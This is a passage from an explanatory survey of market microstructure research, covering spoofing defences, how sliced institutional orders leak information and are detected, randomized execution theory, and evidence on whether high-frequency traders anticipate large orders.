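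Traders can also protect themselves against spoofing. Learners who ignored orders at one price level just behind the best quotes, where spoof orders tend to sit, did nearly as well in markets without spoofing and were harder to fool. Others used the whole order book but then shifted their price by a random amount, which improved their results with or without a spoofer. Learners who combined the two methods earned higher profits and were better protected.

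In all these experiments, somebody designed the spoofer to spoof. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) argue in *Spoofing and Manipulating* that an algorithm that learns to trade by itself can come to manipulate the order book without anyone planning it, and that conditions on Nasdaq favor this. The US ban depends on a person's intent when an order is placed. If such an algorithm spoofed, prosecutors might find no instruction like the one Coscia gave Park.

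## How a sliced institutional order is detected and how the leak is measured

A trader who wants to get ahead of a pension fund must find the fund's orders among everyone else's. In US stocks, anyone who buys market data can try. The data show the price, size, time and venue of every trade but not who made it, as Américo, Bishop and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defining and Controlling Information Leakage in US Equities Trading*. Eight of the paper's nine authors list an affiliation with Proof Trading, a broker that sells execution algorithms.

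Information leakage is whatever an order's execution reveals about the part it has yet to trade. A sliced order can leave several traces:

| Trace | Where it comes from | What an observer looks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regular intervals | A timer that sends a child order every so many seconds | Trades at the same point of a repeating cycle |
| Repeated sizes | Equal slices of the parent order | Too many trades of one exact size |
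| Steady share of volume | A target such as 9 percent of trading | One-sided trades that speed up and slow down with the market |
| Fixed sequence of venues | A program that tries exchanges in a set order | The same exchanges in the same order, moments apart |
| One-sided pressure | The need to buy, or sell, until the order is complete | More trades at the ask than at the bid, for hours |

### Testing for a pattern

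Suppose an observer suspects that somebody is trading every 30 seconds. She imagines a clock whose hand goes round once in 30 seconds, and for each trade she draws an arrow of length one from the center toward the hand's position at that moment. Then she adds the arrows head to tail. Trades at random times mostly cancel out, while trades from a 30-second timer all point the same way. If n trades give a combined arrow of length L, the chance that random times would produce one at least as long is roughly

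e^(−L² / n)

Statisticians call this the Rayleigh test. In a hypothetical hour with 1,000 trades, of which 120 come from the timer, L² is about 120² + 880, or 15,280. The chance of randomly timed trades producing a value at least that large is about one in four million, so she could try a thousand intervals and still trust the result. If the algorithm trades only every two minutes, it makes 30 of the 1,000 trades and the chance rises to about 15 percent, which is too high to rule out random timing.

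Real trades don't arrive at random times, though. Sağlam (2020), in *Order anticipation around predictable trades*, cites earlier evidence that execution algorithms tend to trade around full and half seconds. The observer therefore needs to compare her result with results for the same stock on other days.

Sizes are easier to test. Suppose 2 percent of a stock's trades are usually for exactly 150 shares, and one hour brings 1,040 trades, including 40 slices of 150 from a single order. The observer expects about 21 trades of that size and sees about 60, nearly nine standard deviations too many. If the slices had been 100 shares each, and half of all other trades were also that size, she would expect 520 and see 540, a difference that often occurs by chance.

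One-sided pressure is the hardest trace to remove, because a fund that wants a million shares has to buy them. Américo and colleagues measure it as the volume traded at the best bid minus the volume traded at the best offer, divided by the stock's average daily volume. If an order shifts this figure by 0.2 standard deviations in every ten-minute interval, the shift is too small to detect in any one interval. But the total shift grows in proportion to the number of intervals, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 intervals, or about two and a half trading days, the total is two standard deviations from normal. This calculation assumes that the intervals are independent. In practice, buying tends to follow buying, so the observer has to wait longer.

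Other patterns repeat from day to day. Heston, Korajczyk, Sadka and colleagues (2011), in *Are you trading predictably?*, found that a stock that beats others in a given half hour tends to do so again in the same half hour on later days, especially near the open and the close. Funds that spread an order over several days and trade at the same times each day could cause this. Trading volume showed a similar pattern but did not explain the one in returns, so the cause is still uncertain.

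Occasionally a sliced order is visible in prices without a test. On July 19, 2012, the prices of Coca-Cola, IBM, McDonald's and Apple followed the same sawtooth pattern, alternately falling for half an hour and rising for half an hour. Sağlam suggests that a schedule-based algorithm may have caused this. One of Coca-Cola's later lows came a few minutes early, as one would expect if traders had spotted the pattern and were acting ahead of it.

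### Sağlam's study of 20,000 orders

To find out whether predictable orders cost more, Sağlam used a broker's records of more than 20,000 parent orders from January 2011 to March 2012. The orders came from 146 investors, mostly institutional portfolio managers, and were all for liquid stocks in the S&P 500. The broker executed them all with an algorithm that aimed to match VWAP. The average order was for about $1 million and made up 1.8 percent of the trading in its stock while it ran. The parent orders produced more than 2.5 million child-order trades in total.

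Sağlam built three signals of predictability from the child orders:

- how much the trade sizes varied, with less variation making an order more predictable
- how much the time between successive trades varied, read in the same way
- the correlation between the quantity traded so far and the time elapsed, which is close to 1 when the order trades at a constant rate.

The correlation between elapsed time and total shares bought is a crude measure of how steadily an order trades, because both quantities can only rise. An order that has bought a total of 50, 60, 350 and 400 shares after one, two, three and four minutes is far from steady, but its correlation is 0.93.

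The median order cost 2.7 basis points. After controlling for the usual causes of price impact, Sağlam found that the cost was 1.6 to 1.8 basis points higher when a signal was one standard deviation stronger, depending on the signal. That is only $160 to $180 on a $1 million order, but more than half of the median cost.

A correlation like this could also arise because an order that is already expensive comes to look regular. If the price rises, a buyer's limit orders waiting at the bid go unfilled, and the algorithm may have to buy at the ask at regular times to keep to its schedule. Sağlam guarded against this by controlling for how much each order relied on passive orders, which wait in the book, and marketable orders, which trade at once. He also tested lagged signals.

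His stronger argument uses two outside events that made orders harder to anticipate. One was the SEC's ban on unfiltered market access, which had let trading firms send orders to exchanges through a broker's connection without first passing the broker's risk checks. Those checks slow down traders who need speed to anticipate orders. The other was a rise in noise trading, which is unrelated to information about a stock's value and makes a large order harder to pick out. The extra cost of being predictable shrank in both cases. If regular orders were expensive for a reason unrelated to other traders, slowing those traders down should not have helped.

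This is good evidence, but not proof, that somebody was exploiting regular orders. More noise trading tends to reduce the price impact of all orders, which could also shrink the difference between predictable and unpredictable ones. Other things also changed in 2011, the year of the ban, including a sharp market fall in August. And Sağlam knew which trades belonged to which order, whereas an outsider would have had to work that out. His signals show how regular an order was, not whether anyone noticed. *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* (2020) supports the idea that some traders do notice, because it found that some HFTs consistently trade ahead of other investors' order flow.

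Sağlam considers his results mostly consistent with back-running, in which traders gradually infer what an informed investor knows and trade in the same direction. Their trades add to the price impact late in the order, and the impact lasts because the information was real. Predatory trading against an uninformed investor should leave only a temporary impact. He also found no benefit from predictability among uninformed orders, though market makers might have offered better prices to a large trader who clearly had no private information.

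*Financial Epiplexity*, a theory paper from July 2026, appears to reach the opposite conclusion about steady trading. It proves that trading a fixed quantity over a fixed period leaks the least when the trader keeps a constant share of volume. The proof assumes that leakage rises ever more steeply with the trader's share. If leakage rises with the square of that share, trading 10 percent of volume for four hours leaks 4 × 10² = 400 units, and trading 20 percent for two hours leaks 2 × 20² = 800.

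But the formula counts only how heavily the investor trades at each moment. It has no term for an observer who recognizes the rhythm that Sağlam's signals measure. A fund could get much of the benefit of both steady trading and an irregular rhythm by keeping its hourly share steady and varying the sizes and times of its trades within the hour, which is roughly the aim of randomized schedules.

### Implementation shortfall

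Funds usually measure the cost of an order by its implementation shortfall, the gap between the price when they decided to trade and the average price they got. For a purchase it is

(average price paid − starting price) / starting price

and for a sale the sign is reversed. A fuller version adds the cost of shares the fund wanted but never bought.

The measured shortfall depends heavily on the starting price. In the earlier invented example, a fund paid an average of $10.055 a share for stock that had started at $10.00, a shortfall of 55 basis points. When somebody bought ahead of it, the average rose to $10.075, which is 75 basis points above the original $10.00. But the early purchase had already lifted the price to $10.02 when the fund's first slice traded, and measured from there the shortfall is still 55 basis points. A fund that measures from its first trade would miss the entire $2,000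 it lost.

Measuring from an earlier time captures that loss, along with everything else that moved the price. Suppose a stock rises by 1 percent while a fund is buying it. The shortfall is the same whether the fund's own purchases used up the shares on offer, other funds read the same research and started buying that morning, there was good news about the industry, or somebody detected the order.

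Checking the price after each trade can make a leak look like a good result. Polidore, Li and Chen, writing for the broker ITG in the magazine The TRADE, distinguish information leakage from adverse selection, which happens when a better-informed trader sells to a waiting buyer just before the price falls. The usual test for adverse selection counts a price rise after a fill as good for the buyer. It does so even if the buyer's own order is leaking and pushing the price up, so a trading venue that exposed every order could rank near the top. Polidore and colleagues conclude that leakage concerns the whole parent order and can occur without a single fill.

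Price noise also makes the leak hard to measure, as Bishop and Schoenbauer stress in *Refining Proxy Symbol Selection for Distilled Impact*. Comparing a stock with similar ones removes some of the price movement unrelated to the order, but it can't separate the fund's own impact from other traders' reactions to it.

### Randomized trials between brokers

A fund can partly solve this problem by assigning orders to brokers at random. News and other funds' trading then affect each broker's orders equally on average, and any lasting difference in cost comes from the brokers. Many funds already use an "algo wheel", a program that allocates orders among brokers and compares the results. Some wheels send more orders to the brokers that have done well while still testing the rest.

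*Optimizing Broker Performance Evaluation* (2024) describes the standard comparison, which fits each broker's costs to a fixed charge plus a part that grows with order size. The differences between brokers are small relative to the noise. Suppose the costs of individual orders have a standard deviation of 50 basis points, a plausible figure for orders that run for an hour or more, and one broker's algorithm really costs 1.7 basis points more than another's, about the size of Sağlam's effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a trial needs about 13,600 orders per broker, or 27,000 in all. Sağlam's data has about 20,000. A fund that compares 20 equally good brokers should also expect one of them to look significantly different by luck.

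ITG's article in The TRADE recommends randomized trials for dark pools, venues that don't display orders before they trade. An algorithm may use more than 20 of them, and the article reports that a small number failed ITG's standards. Its broader claim that dark pools generally leak less than exchanges or human brokers deserves more caution, because ITG ran a dark pool. The same caution applies to an ITG survey, cited by Sağlam, in which about half of the investors named schedule-based algorithms as their biggest source of leakage. Investors' impressions, like their cost figures, also don't separate impact from leakage.

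Such a trial should randomly assign whole parent orders to pools. If a fund instead randomly splits child orders between a leaky pool and a safe one, the leak raises the price for all later child orders, including those in the safe pool, so the two pools look alike. Randomizing parent orders gives far fewer observations.

Even a perfect trial shows only which broker costs less, not whether the difference came from leakage or from something else, such as one algorithm paying the spread too often.

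### Training a classifier to find one's own orders

A broker can try to detect its own orders. *Cracking the Code*, a BNP Paribas marketing paper for the bank's trading clients, describes how the bank took a large number of its own algorithmic orders that ran for more than 30 minutes and reconstructed market conditions at several points in each. The bank added an equal number of moments when no such order was live, and trained a model based on decision trees to tell the two apart.

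The model's estimates of the chance that an order was live typically ranged from 30 to 70 percent. The bank reasons that, without leakage, a correct model's estimate would always be 50 percent.

A model can learn to predict clients' orders even if the orders themselves leave no trace, because clients don't time them at random. If clients tend to buy after a price rise, the model can learn that orders often follow price rises. Large recent returns were among the most informative features, along with newly established best prices, the sudden disappearance of large orders on the opposite side of the book, and many large orders waiting on the algorithm's own side.

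The even split between live and empty moments also overstates how well an observer can detect an order. If an order is live only 5 percent of the time, a signal that the model would rate as a 70 percent chance of a live order raises the actual chance to just 11 percent. In the earlier invented example, a trader needed a chance above 10 percent to profit from buying early, and she also had to know the order's direction and size.

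The classifier is more useful for fixing the trading algorithm. When it relies on an odd signature, such as a particular sequence of actions, BNP Paribas can remove or randomize that sequence and retrain the classifier. The remaining detectable pattern comes mostly from actions no algorithm can avoid, such as placing orders in the book and taking other traders' orders. The bank uses a separate model to choose between placing and taking at each moment, and reports significantly lower estimated costs than from always doing one or the other. These are the bank's own estimates, and the paper gives no figures that a client could check.

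The patent application *AI-Based Real-Time Prediction Engine Apparatuses, Methods and Systems* describes a system that labels trades in the market data with the type of algorithm or client that probably made them. If a group of labels matches trades that the user's own order produced, the system raises a leakage alert.

### Limiting what an observer can learn

Américo and colleagues measure the leak without using prices. In their model, a trader, Alice, is watched by an observer, Eve, who knows how the market usually behaves and measures some feature of it, such as volume pressure. Alice must limit her trading so that no result Eve could see becomes more than e^ε times as likely, or less than 1/e^ε times as likely, as it would be without her. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without revealing whether any particular person's data went into them.

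If Alice is equally likely to be present or absent, Eve guesses correctly with a probability of at most

1/2 + (e^ε − 1) / 4

That is 52.5 percent when e^ε is 1.1 and 75 percent when e^ε is 2. The authors then used linear programming to find the most Alice can trade within the limit.

The paper tests this on SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, using ten-minute readings of volume pressure from the first quarter of 2023 and the generous limit of 2. When Alice could see each interval's pressure before deciding what to add, she could add 10.64 steps on average, each equal to 0.01 percent of a day's volume. An average ten minutes contains about 2.6 percent of a day's volume, so her 0.11 percent is about 4 percent of the trading in that interval, or somewhat more if some of her orders wait in the book and add no pressure. The paper's own figure, a little over 10 percent of trading volume,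 is an artifact of dividing 10.64 by a market average of 100.92 on a scale where 100 means no pressure.

When Alice knew nothing about the interval in advance, she could hardly trade. Extreme readings are so rare in a normal market that even a small purchase could make one much more likely. Smoothing the data and letting her break the limit in the most extreme 5 percent of cases on each side allowed her 6.97 steps.

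These results cover a single interval. Over several intervals, the values of ε add up. If Alice trades all day and wants to keep the total at e^ε = 2, her trading in each of the 39 intervals can change the probabilities by only about 1.8 percent. Américo and colleagues show that she can carry any unused ε forward to later intervals.

The method can warn a fund about a leak before anyone exploits it, and it doesn't need thousands of noisy prices. But its designers acknowledge that it protects only against the measurements they thought of. Eve might watch order sizes instead of volume pressure. The method also doesn't estimate a leak's cost in dollars, which a fund needs to know to decide how much trading more slowly is worth.

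### What dealers and brokers learn directly

In bonds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs), investors often reveal their orders by requesting quotes from several dealers before trading with the one offering the best price. According to The DESK's *Measuring implicit costs and market impact in credit trading*, the more the market learns during this comparison, the more others adjust their prices or positions before the investor trades. Asking more dealers increases competition, but it also means that more losing dealers have seen the request.

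The asset manager BlackRock estimated in 2023 that leakage from sending ETF requests to several dealers could cost as much as 0.73 percent, or $7,300 on a $1 million trade, according to Global Trading's *Information leakage*. This is an upper estimate, so it can't be compared with Sağlam's median of 2.7 basis points. As with any such estimate, it is also hard to separate leakage from ordinary price impact.

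A broker sees a client's trades without having to detect them. *Strategic Learning and Trading in Broker-Mediated Markets* (Agsha, Drissi and Sánchez-Betancourt, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a broker who trades with an informed client and estimates what the client knows. The information in the client's trades was worth about as much to the broker as transaction costs, partly at the client's expense. When the broker could learn only from market prices, it did no better than with a naive strategy.

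A bank's own publications can also expose its clients. *Atlas-X Equity Financing* (2024) examines "axe" lists, in which a bank advertises the positions it wants to trade. The bank's published figure tends to fall when a client buys and rise when the client sells. The paper defines leakage as the probability of correctly guessing the client's direction from the change in the list over a few days. The bank knows which way the client traded, so it can measure leakage without using prices. The result still has to be compared with a baseline, because if a client buys on 60 percent of occasions, always guessing "buying" will be right 60 percent of the time without looking at the list.

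## Randomised execution and the theory of hiding an order

*Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2002) showed that when other traders know a fund has to sell, they may do better to sell alongside it and buy later than to compete for its shares immediately. The fund's best protection is to keep them uncertain about how much it still has to sell, which sometimes means trading partly at random.

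### When everyone knows who must sell

Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model has a few large traders, such as hedge funds, and many long-term investors, such as pension funds. At a certain moment all the large traders learn which of them are in distress and must sell everything they hold. The long-term investors don't try to forecast prices. They buy more when the price is lower, so that

p = μ − λ(S − X)

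Here μ is the asset's expected final value, S is the total number of shares, X is the number that the large traders hold, and λ is how far the price falls for each share they sell.

In the paper's example, μ is 140, S is 40 and λ is 1. Two large traders each hold 8 shares and can hold at most 10, and one of them has to sell.

| Moment | Distressed trader's shares | Rival's shares | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
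| Before the sale | 8 | 8 | 116 |
| Both have sold | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The rival has bought back | 0 | 10 | 110 |

The price overshoots, falling below the level where it later settles. The distressed trader gets an average of 108 a share. If the rival had kept his 8 shares, the price would have fallen only to 108 and the distressed trader's average would have been 112, so the rival's selling costs him 32 in all. The rival gains the same 32, because he sells his 8 shares at an average of 108 and buys them back at an average of 104. The long-term investors as a group buy and sell at the same prices, so they neither gain nor lose.

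The rival keeps selling below 110, even though he knows the price will return to that level. He sells his last share for 101 on average and can buy it back at 100.50, because the distressed trader is still pushing the price down.

Predation of this kind requires rivals to have limited money. If they could buy without limit, they would drive the price up to 140 and the distressed trader would have no problem. They must also have little room for more shares. With two healthy traders and one in distress, the healthy ones prey only if all three start with at least half of their maximum holding. Otherwise the healthy traders compete to buy from the start.

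Having more predators also helps the distressed seller, because each wants to buy back before the others do. Brunnermeier and Pedersen hold the total shares and capital constant and put a third of the traders in distress. By their formulas, the price then overshoots by 3.3 points with two predators, 0.8 with six and 0.3 with 18.

Predators can also create the distress, if their selling pushes another trader's wealth below the level at which lenders make him sell. A fund in difficulty therefore has good reason to hide its trouble, even when it needs a loan to survive. When the bank UBS Warburg proposed to hire the traders of the collapsed energy company Enron without taking over their positions, opponents objected that those traders would know what Enron had to sell.

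Brunnermeier and Pedersen's evidence for predation is mostly anecdotal. They quote a *Business Week* report that Goldman Sachs and others sold the same assets as the failing hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998.

The overshooting also depends on how price impact behaves. In Strehle's model, price impact fades over time, and the price usually doesn't overshoot. The largest price drop generally gets smaller as more traders anticipate the sale. These traders sell in a burst at the beginning, so the price drops early and then stays almost flat. The model also includes trading costs that rise with the square of trading speed, and Strehle leaves open whether these costs or the fading impact prevent the overshooting.

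The seller still pays more, but the effect of extra rivals depends on their trading costs. If those costs are low, one or two rivals take all the available profit, and further ones compete it away, which helps the seller. If the costs are high, each new rival makes the sale more expensive. The seller's best schedule hardly changes in response, and Strehle suggests that she can do little to avoid exploitation. But he assumes that everyone knows the size of her order from the start, and a seller who has kept it secret has more options.

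### A rival who has to guess

Moallemi, Park and Van Roy (2008), in *Strategic Execution in the Presence of an Uninformed Arbitrageur*, modeled a rival who doesn't know how much the seller has and tries to work it out from prices. In each period the price changes by

λ(u + v) + ε

where u is the seller's trade, v is the rival's trade and ε is random. After a fall in the price, the rival can't be sure whether the seller or chance caused it. How much he learns depends on what Moallemi and colleagues call relative volume, his initial uncertainty about the seller's position divided by the usual amount of random trading in one period.

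If the cost of selling everything at once is set at 1, the cheapest schedule without a rival is equal slices, which cost 0.525 over 20 periods. But the early slices reveal to a rival that more will follow. When there is a rival and relative volume is high, equal slices cost up to twice as much as the best schedule, and the seller would do better to sell everything at once.

She can hide completely by waiting and selling half in each of the last two periods, at a cost of 0.75. The rival can detect the first sale but can't get ahead of the second, because any order he sends in response trades at the same price as hers.

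The best schedule lies between these two. If relative volume is low, the seller can ignore the rival and use equal slices. If it is high, she sells nearly everything at the end. In between, she tracks what the rival can infer from prices. She slows down when random price moves have misled him about how much she has left to sell, and speeds up when his estimate becomes more accurate. At some intermediate volumes, this costs close to 20 percent less than selling at a constant rate over the best fixed period. Her rule contains no randomness, but her trades are hard to predict because they respond to random price moves.

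The model probably exaggerates the danger of equal slices, since it doesn't limit the size of the rival's position. If the first of 20 slices reveals the seller, the rival's best response is to sell short about two and a half times as many shares as she set out to sell. The model also assumes that both sides know things they normally wouldn't. The rival knows when the selling will start and end, and the seller knows what he believes about her.

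### Why a trader might toss a coin

Market noise can't hide an order if the rival can see the order itself or knows the rule that generates it, so the trader needs randomness of her own. A small invented game shows how much she needs.

A fund will trade in one of n time slots, and a predator may bet on one of them. If he guesses right he gains 10, and if he guesses wrong he loses 4. When all slots are equally likely, his expected gain is

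10 × 1/n − 4 × (n − 1)/n = 14/n − 4

With three slots he gains about 0.67 per attempt, so he attacks. With four he loses 0.5 and stays away.

The fund has to pick a slot at random every day. If it picks once and keeps that slot, the predator finds it after a few days and gains 10 every day after that.

The slots don't have to be equally likely, but none can have a chance above 4/14, or about 28.6 percent. Suppose one of the four slots is in the busiest part of the day and is cheaper to trade in. The fund can use that slot 28 percent of the time and each of the others 24 percent, and the predator still loses on average. If the fund used it 40 percent of the time, the predator would gain an average of 1.6 per attempt by always betting on it.

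Larger orders need more slots. If a correct guess is worth 20 instead of 10, the predator breaks even with six slots, and the fund needs seven to keep him away. If a leak lets the predator rule out one of four slots, he is back to guessing among three and makes money.

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a plan that leaves the choice to chance. The slot game simplifies the problem by assuming that the whole order trades at once. If a fund instead spreads its order over many slots, a predator who misses the first trade can still get ahead of the rest.

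### When every trade becomes public

Company insiders must publicly report their trades after making them. Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, asked how an insider who knows more than the market about a share's value would trade under this rule. They started from Kyle's 1985 model, in which an informed trader's orders mix with those of noise traders. Market makers see only the total and set the price at their best estimate of the share's value.

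Suppose the insider always bought 1,000 shares for every dollar by which the share was undervalued. Anyone who read her report could divide her purchase by 1,000 to work out the true value, and she would make no profit on later trades. But if the market relied on this rule, she could sell a few undervalued shares, wait for the price to fall, and then buy heavily at a price that was too low, so the rule can't last. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011) extends the model to several insiders and states that no "invertible" strategy, one that lets others work back from the trade to the information, can be part of an equilibrium.

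The insider instead trades

x = β(v − p₀) + z

where v is the share's true value, p₀ is the current price, β is how strongly she acts on the difference, and z is a random number from a bell curve centered on zero. The amount of noise must leave her indifferent among all possible trades. If one trade promised more than the others, she would always choose it and the market would learn to read it. *Mandatory Disclosure in Oligopolistic Market Making* (2026) applies the same condition to a market with several competing market makers. In the last round the insider adds no noise, because she has no later trades to protect.

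With two rounds and equal noise trading in each, half the variance of the insider's first trade comes from her information and half from a random adjustment she adds to it. Suppose a share is priced at $20, its true value has a standard deviation of $1, and the noise traders' net orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares a round. An insider who knows that the share is worth $21 then buys 707 shares on average in the first round, and her random adjustment has a standard deviation of 707 shares. The adjustment leads her to sell about one time in six, even though she knows the share is underpriced.

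| Her first trade | Expected profit on it | Price after her report | Expected profit on second trade | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buys 1,414 | $707 | $21.00 | $0 | $707 |
| Buys 707 | $530 | $20.50 | $177 | $707 |
| None | $0 | $20.00 | $707 | $707 |
| Sells 300 | −$332 | $19.79 | $1,039 | $707 |

These profits are based on the difference between the price she trades at and the true value of $21. The price in the middle column depends only on her reported trade, because once that trade is public, the total order flow adds nothing to the market makers' estimate of the value. *Impact of heterogenous prior beliefs and disclosed insider trades* (2011) notes this last point for a similar model.

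Hiding limits the insider's loss from having to report her trades but doesn't prevent it. In this example she makes $707 on average across the share's possible values, against about $878 if she didn't have to report. Her reported trade removes half the variance in the market's estimate, whereas an unreported one would remove about 31 percent. Huddart and colleagues likewise found that disclosure lowers insiders' profits and moves prices toward true values sooner.

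### Hiding from a back-runner

Most investors don't have to report each trade, but somebody may still detect it. *Back-Running* (Yang and Zhu, 2020) replaces the public report with a back-runner. After an informed investor's order has traded, he receives an imprecise signal of its size and competes with her in the next round. Yang and Zhu have in mind signals that he obtains without breaching a duty or misusing confidential information.

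If the signal is accurate, the investor randomizes her first order, much as the insider does. If it is too imprecise, she does not randomize, because the errors in the signal already hide her. This agrees with the result of Moallemi and colleagues, whose seller relies on random price movements and does not need to randomize.

Yang and Zhu found that a more accurate signal can reduce the back-runner's profit and increase the investor's. In that case, the back-runner would gain by convincing the investor that the signal is less accurate than it is, but their model doesn't allow him to do this.

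In Xu and Cheng's *Trading Large Orders in the Presence of Multiple High-Frequency Anticipatory Traders* (2024), several HFTs detect the investor's first order and have time to trade before her second. Her first order again has the form β(v − p₀) + z. Her best strategy depends on how willing the HFTs are to hold shares. Those who don't mind holding them buy ahead of her and keep buying when her second order arrives. Those who want to hold few shares buy ahead and then sell to her, which at least makes her second purchase easier.

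Xu and Cheng advise an investor to randomize when there are more than three HFTs of any kind. With three or fewer, she should still randomize if they all keep buying and have precise signals, but she needn't if they all sell to her and the market is sufficiently active. They also found that speed, like accuracy, can backfire on HFTs who keep buying, because the investor adds more noise when they can act sooner.

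These models of disclosure and back-running concern investors who have private information about a share's value. A pension fund that sells shares to pay pensions has no such information and needs to hide only how much it will sell and when, so the slot game and the model of Moallemi and colleagues describe its position better.

### What execution desks vary

An execution algorithm can vary four things without changing the parent order.

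| What varies | What an observer can no longer rely on | What it may cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the child orders | Too many trades of one size | More price impact from the larger ones |
| Time between them | A regular clock | Trading when the market is quiet |
| Venue | The same exchanges in the same order | Missing the best price elsewhere |
| Order type | Steady buying at the ask | Paying the spread more often, or waiting in vain |

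A simple TWAP algorithm splits a purchase of 80,000 shares into orders of 1,000 every three minutes. A randomized version might buy between 500 and 1,500 shares at a random moment in each three-minute window, pick at random among the venues with the best price, and sometimes wait at the bid instead of buying at the ask.

Xu and Cheng cite evidence that institutions also spread orders over several brokers to limit leakage, so that no single broker sees everything. They also cite research showing that investors use hidden orders, which sit in an exchange's order book but are not displayed. Exchanges usually fill visible orders at the same price first, so a hidden order may wait longer or never trade.

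Institutions can also send orders to dark pools, but many of these pools take their prices from the public exchanges. According to Föllmer and Schied, this makes it easier for a predator to manipulate the public price and profit from hidden orders in the pool, a technique called "fishing".

### The price of randomness

Go back to the fund that buys 100,000 shares in ten slices, in a market where every 10,000 shares raise the price by one cent. Its cost above the starting price is

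½ × k × (Q² + the sum of q² over all slices)

where k is the price move per share, Q is the whole order and q is the size of one slice. Equal slices make the sum of squares as small as possible and cost $5,500. If the fund instead uses five slices of 5,000 and five of 15,000, in random order, it pays $5,625.

The early buyer in that example cost the fund $2,000, so random sizes are worth their $125 cost if they reduce the chance of such an attack by more than 6.25 percentage points. They might well do that against an observer who counts repeated sizes, but they would not help against one who compares buying volume with selling volume.

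Random timing adds risk, because a fund that waits longer is exposed to more news. In a stock whose daily price changes have a standard deviation of 2 percent, delaying a $1 million order by an hour exposes the fund to a typical gain or loss of about $8,000. By comparison, the median order in Sağlam's data cost only $270 per million dollars. The gains and losses average out for an investor who trades thousands of times a year, but not for one with a single large order. Hiding an order doesn't always increase risk, though. With a rival present, the best schedule in the model of Moallemi and colleagues gave less variable results than selling in equal slices or in two late sales.

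Brokers also have a reason to avoid randomness. If a client judges an algorithm by how closely it matches VWAP, each random departure from the volume schedule counts as an error, even if it prevented a loss, because nobody can see the loss that was avoided. Sağlam's comparison doesn't measure the benefit of randomizing. To measure it, a broker would have to turn randomization on and off at random for otherwise similar orders.

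Randomization can also leave patterns. The randomized TWAP above doesn't trade at fixed three-minute intervals, but it still trades exactly once in every three-minute window, which is more regular than truly random trading. If the algorithm drops the windows and trades at random times, it will sometimes fall behind and have to catch up before the deadline. An observer can then look for bursts of buying near the close.

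A fund could also try to disguise its direction by occasionally selling, as the insider does in Huddart and colleagues' model. In the ten-slice example, selling 10,000 shares and buying them back costs $100 plus the spread, and the fund still buys a net 100,000 shares over the day.

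## Whether anticipating large orders raises costs or speeds up prices

Funds pay to disguise their orders because they believe that being anticipated costs them money. Economists disagree about whether anticipating orders harms anyone else. Critics base their case on the cost of researching a company, and defenders base theirs on how quickly the share price becomes accurate.

### Copying a fund that did the research

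Critics argue that a fund can recover what it pays analysts to research a company only by trading before the price reflects their findings. A trader who detects the fund's orders and copies them raises the price while the fund is still buying. The copier takes part of the gain without having paid for the research, so, critics say, the fund expects to earn less from its next project and may not begin it.

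Suppose a fund spends $60,000 on research and learns that a share priced at $20 is worth $21. It buys 100,000 shares at an average of $20.30 and makes $10,000 after research costs. If copiers raise its average price to $20.45, it loses $5,000 instead. A fund that expected this wouldn't have done the research, and the price would have stayed at $20 until the company published its results.

Defenders answer that once the fund has done the research, copiers bring the price to $21 sooner. People who sell their shares that afternoon get a price closer to what the shares are worth. Many copiers are also market makers, who sell to funds at other times. If they compete hard enough, they pass on what they earn from large orders by charging everyone a smaller spread.

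Both arguments can hold for the same order, because one concerns how fast existing knowledge gets into prices and the other how much knowledge people produce. Aquilina and Ysusi (2016), in *Are high-frequency traders anticipating the order flow?*, a paper for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, argue that which effect matters more depends on whether the information would have come out without the fund's research. Discouraging the research saves wasted effort if the company is about to publish the same facts, since the fund gains only a head start, but society loses something if nobody else would have found them.

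When a fund sells only to raise cash, copying its order moves the price away from the share's value, so fast traders' effect on the price depends on whether they sell too or buy.

### A lead of up to 30 seconds

Hirschey's *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?* provides the most direct evidence that some HFTs trade ahead of other investors. For each second of trading in Nasdaq data from 2009, Hirschey ranked stocks by how heavily HFTs had bought or sold them with orders that execute immediately. HFTs' purchases and sales predicted those of other investors over the next 30 seconds.

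The same pattern would appear if news reached everyone and HFTs acted on it first. Hirschey reports that faster reactions to news or past returns do not explain his results, and neither does trend-chasing by slower investors. The lead was also stronger when slower investors found it harder to disguise their orders, which shouldn't matter if HFTs were only reacting to news first.

Aquilina and Ysusi looked for the same behavior in 120 UK stocks in 2013. They had the complete order books of three venues that together accounted for about 85 percent of the volume traded on exchanges, and could see which member firm sent each order. They compared 26 HFTs with firms that neither did fast trading themselves nor gave fast traders access to the market.

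They began with orders that one slow firm sends to several venues within a few milliseconds. An HFT that saw the first order trade might withdraw its offer elsewhere, or buy, before the next order arrived. HFTs did one or the other in fewer than 7 percent of cases. The rate was about the same between any two orders in the same direction, whoever had sent them, so they found no sign of systematic anticipation at this speed.

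Over periods of seconds, the results looked more like Hirschey's. The HFT on the other side of a slow firm's trade had initiated about 4 percent of the previous ten trades when the slow firm's trade was small or medium-sized, and about 8 percent when it was one of the largest. The shares that HFTs bought most aggressively also kept rising for the next 30 seconds. Slow firms went on buying them during that time, while HFTs as a group stopped adding to their positions.

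Aquilina and Ysusi would not call this anticipation, because they couldn't rule out that HFTs had reacted faster to public information. Hirschey's tests make anticipation the better explanation for Nasdaq, though his data excluded trades on other venues. Neither study followed individual parent orders, so neither could measure how much a fund would lose if it still had hours of trading left.

### Four institutions trading Swedish shares

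*High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2017) investigated this by following ten large high-frequency traders through 5,136 institutional orders between January 2011 and March 2013. The orders came from the trading records of two mutual funds, a sovereign wealth fund and a pension fund. The study could identify the high-frequency traders by name because the main exchange for Swedish shares at the time published a daily record of which member firms had traded with each other. The average order was for $2.2 million and took a little over four hours.

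They compared what the HFTs did with the predictions of three theories, shown here for a fund that is buying.

| | HFTs early in the order | HFTs late in the order | Price after the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market making | Sell | Sell | Falls back |
| Predatory trading | Buy | Sell | Falls back |
| Back-running | Still learning | Buy | Stays up |
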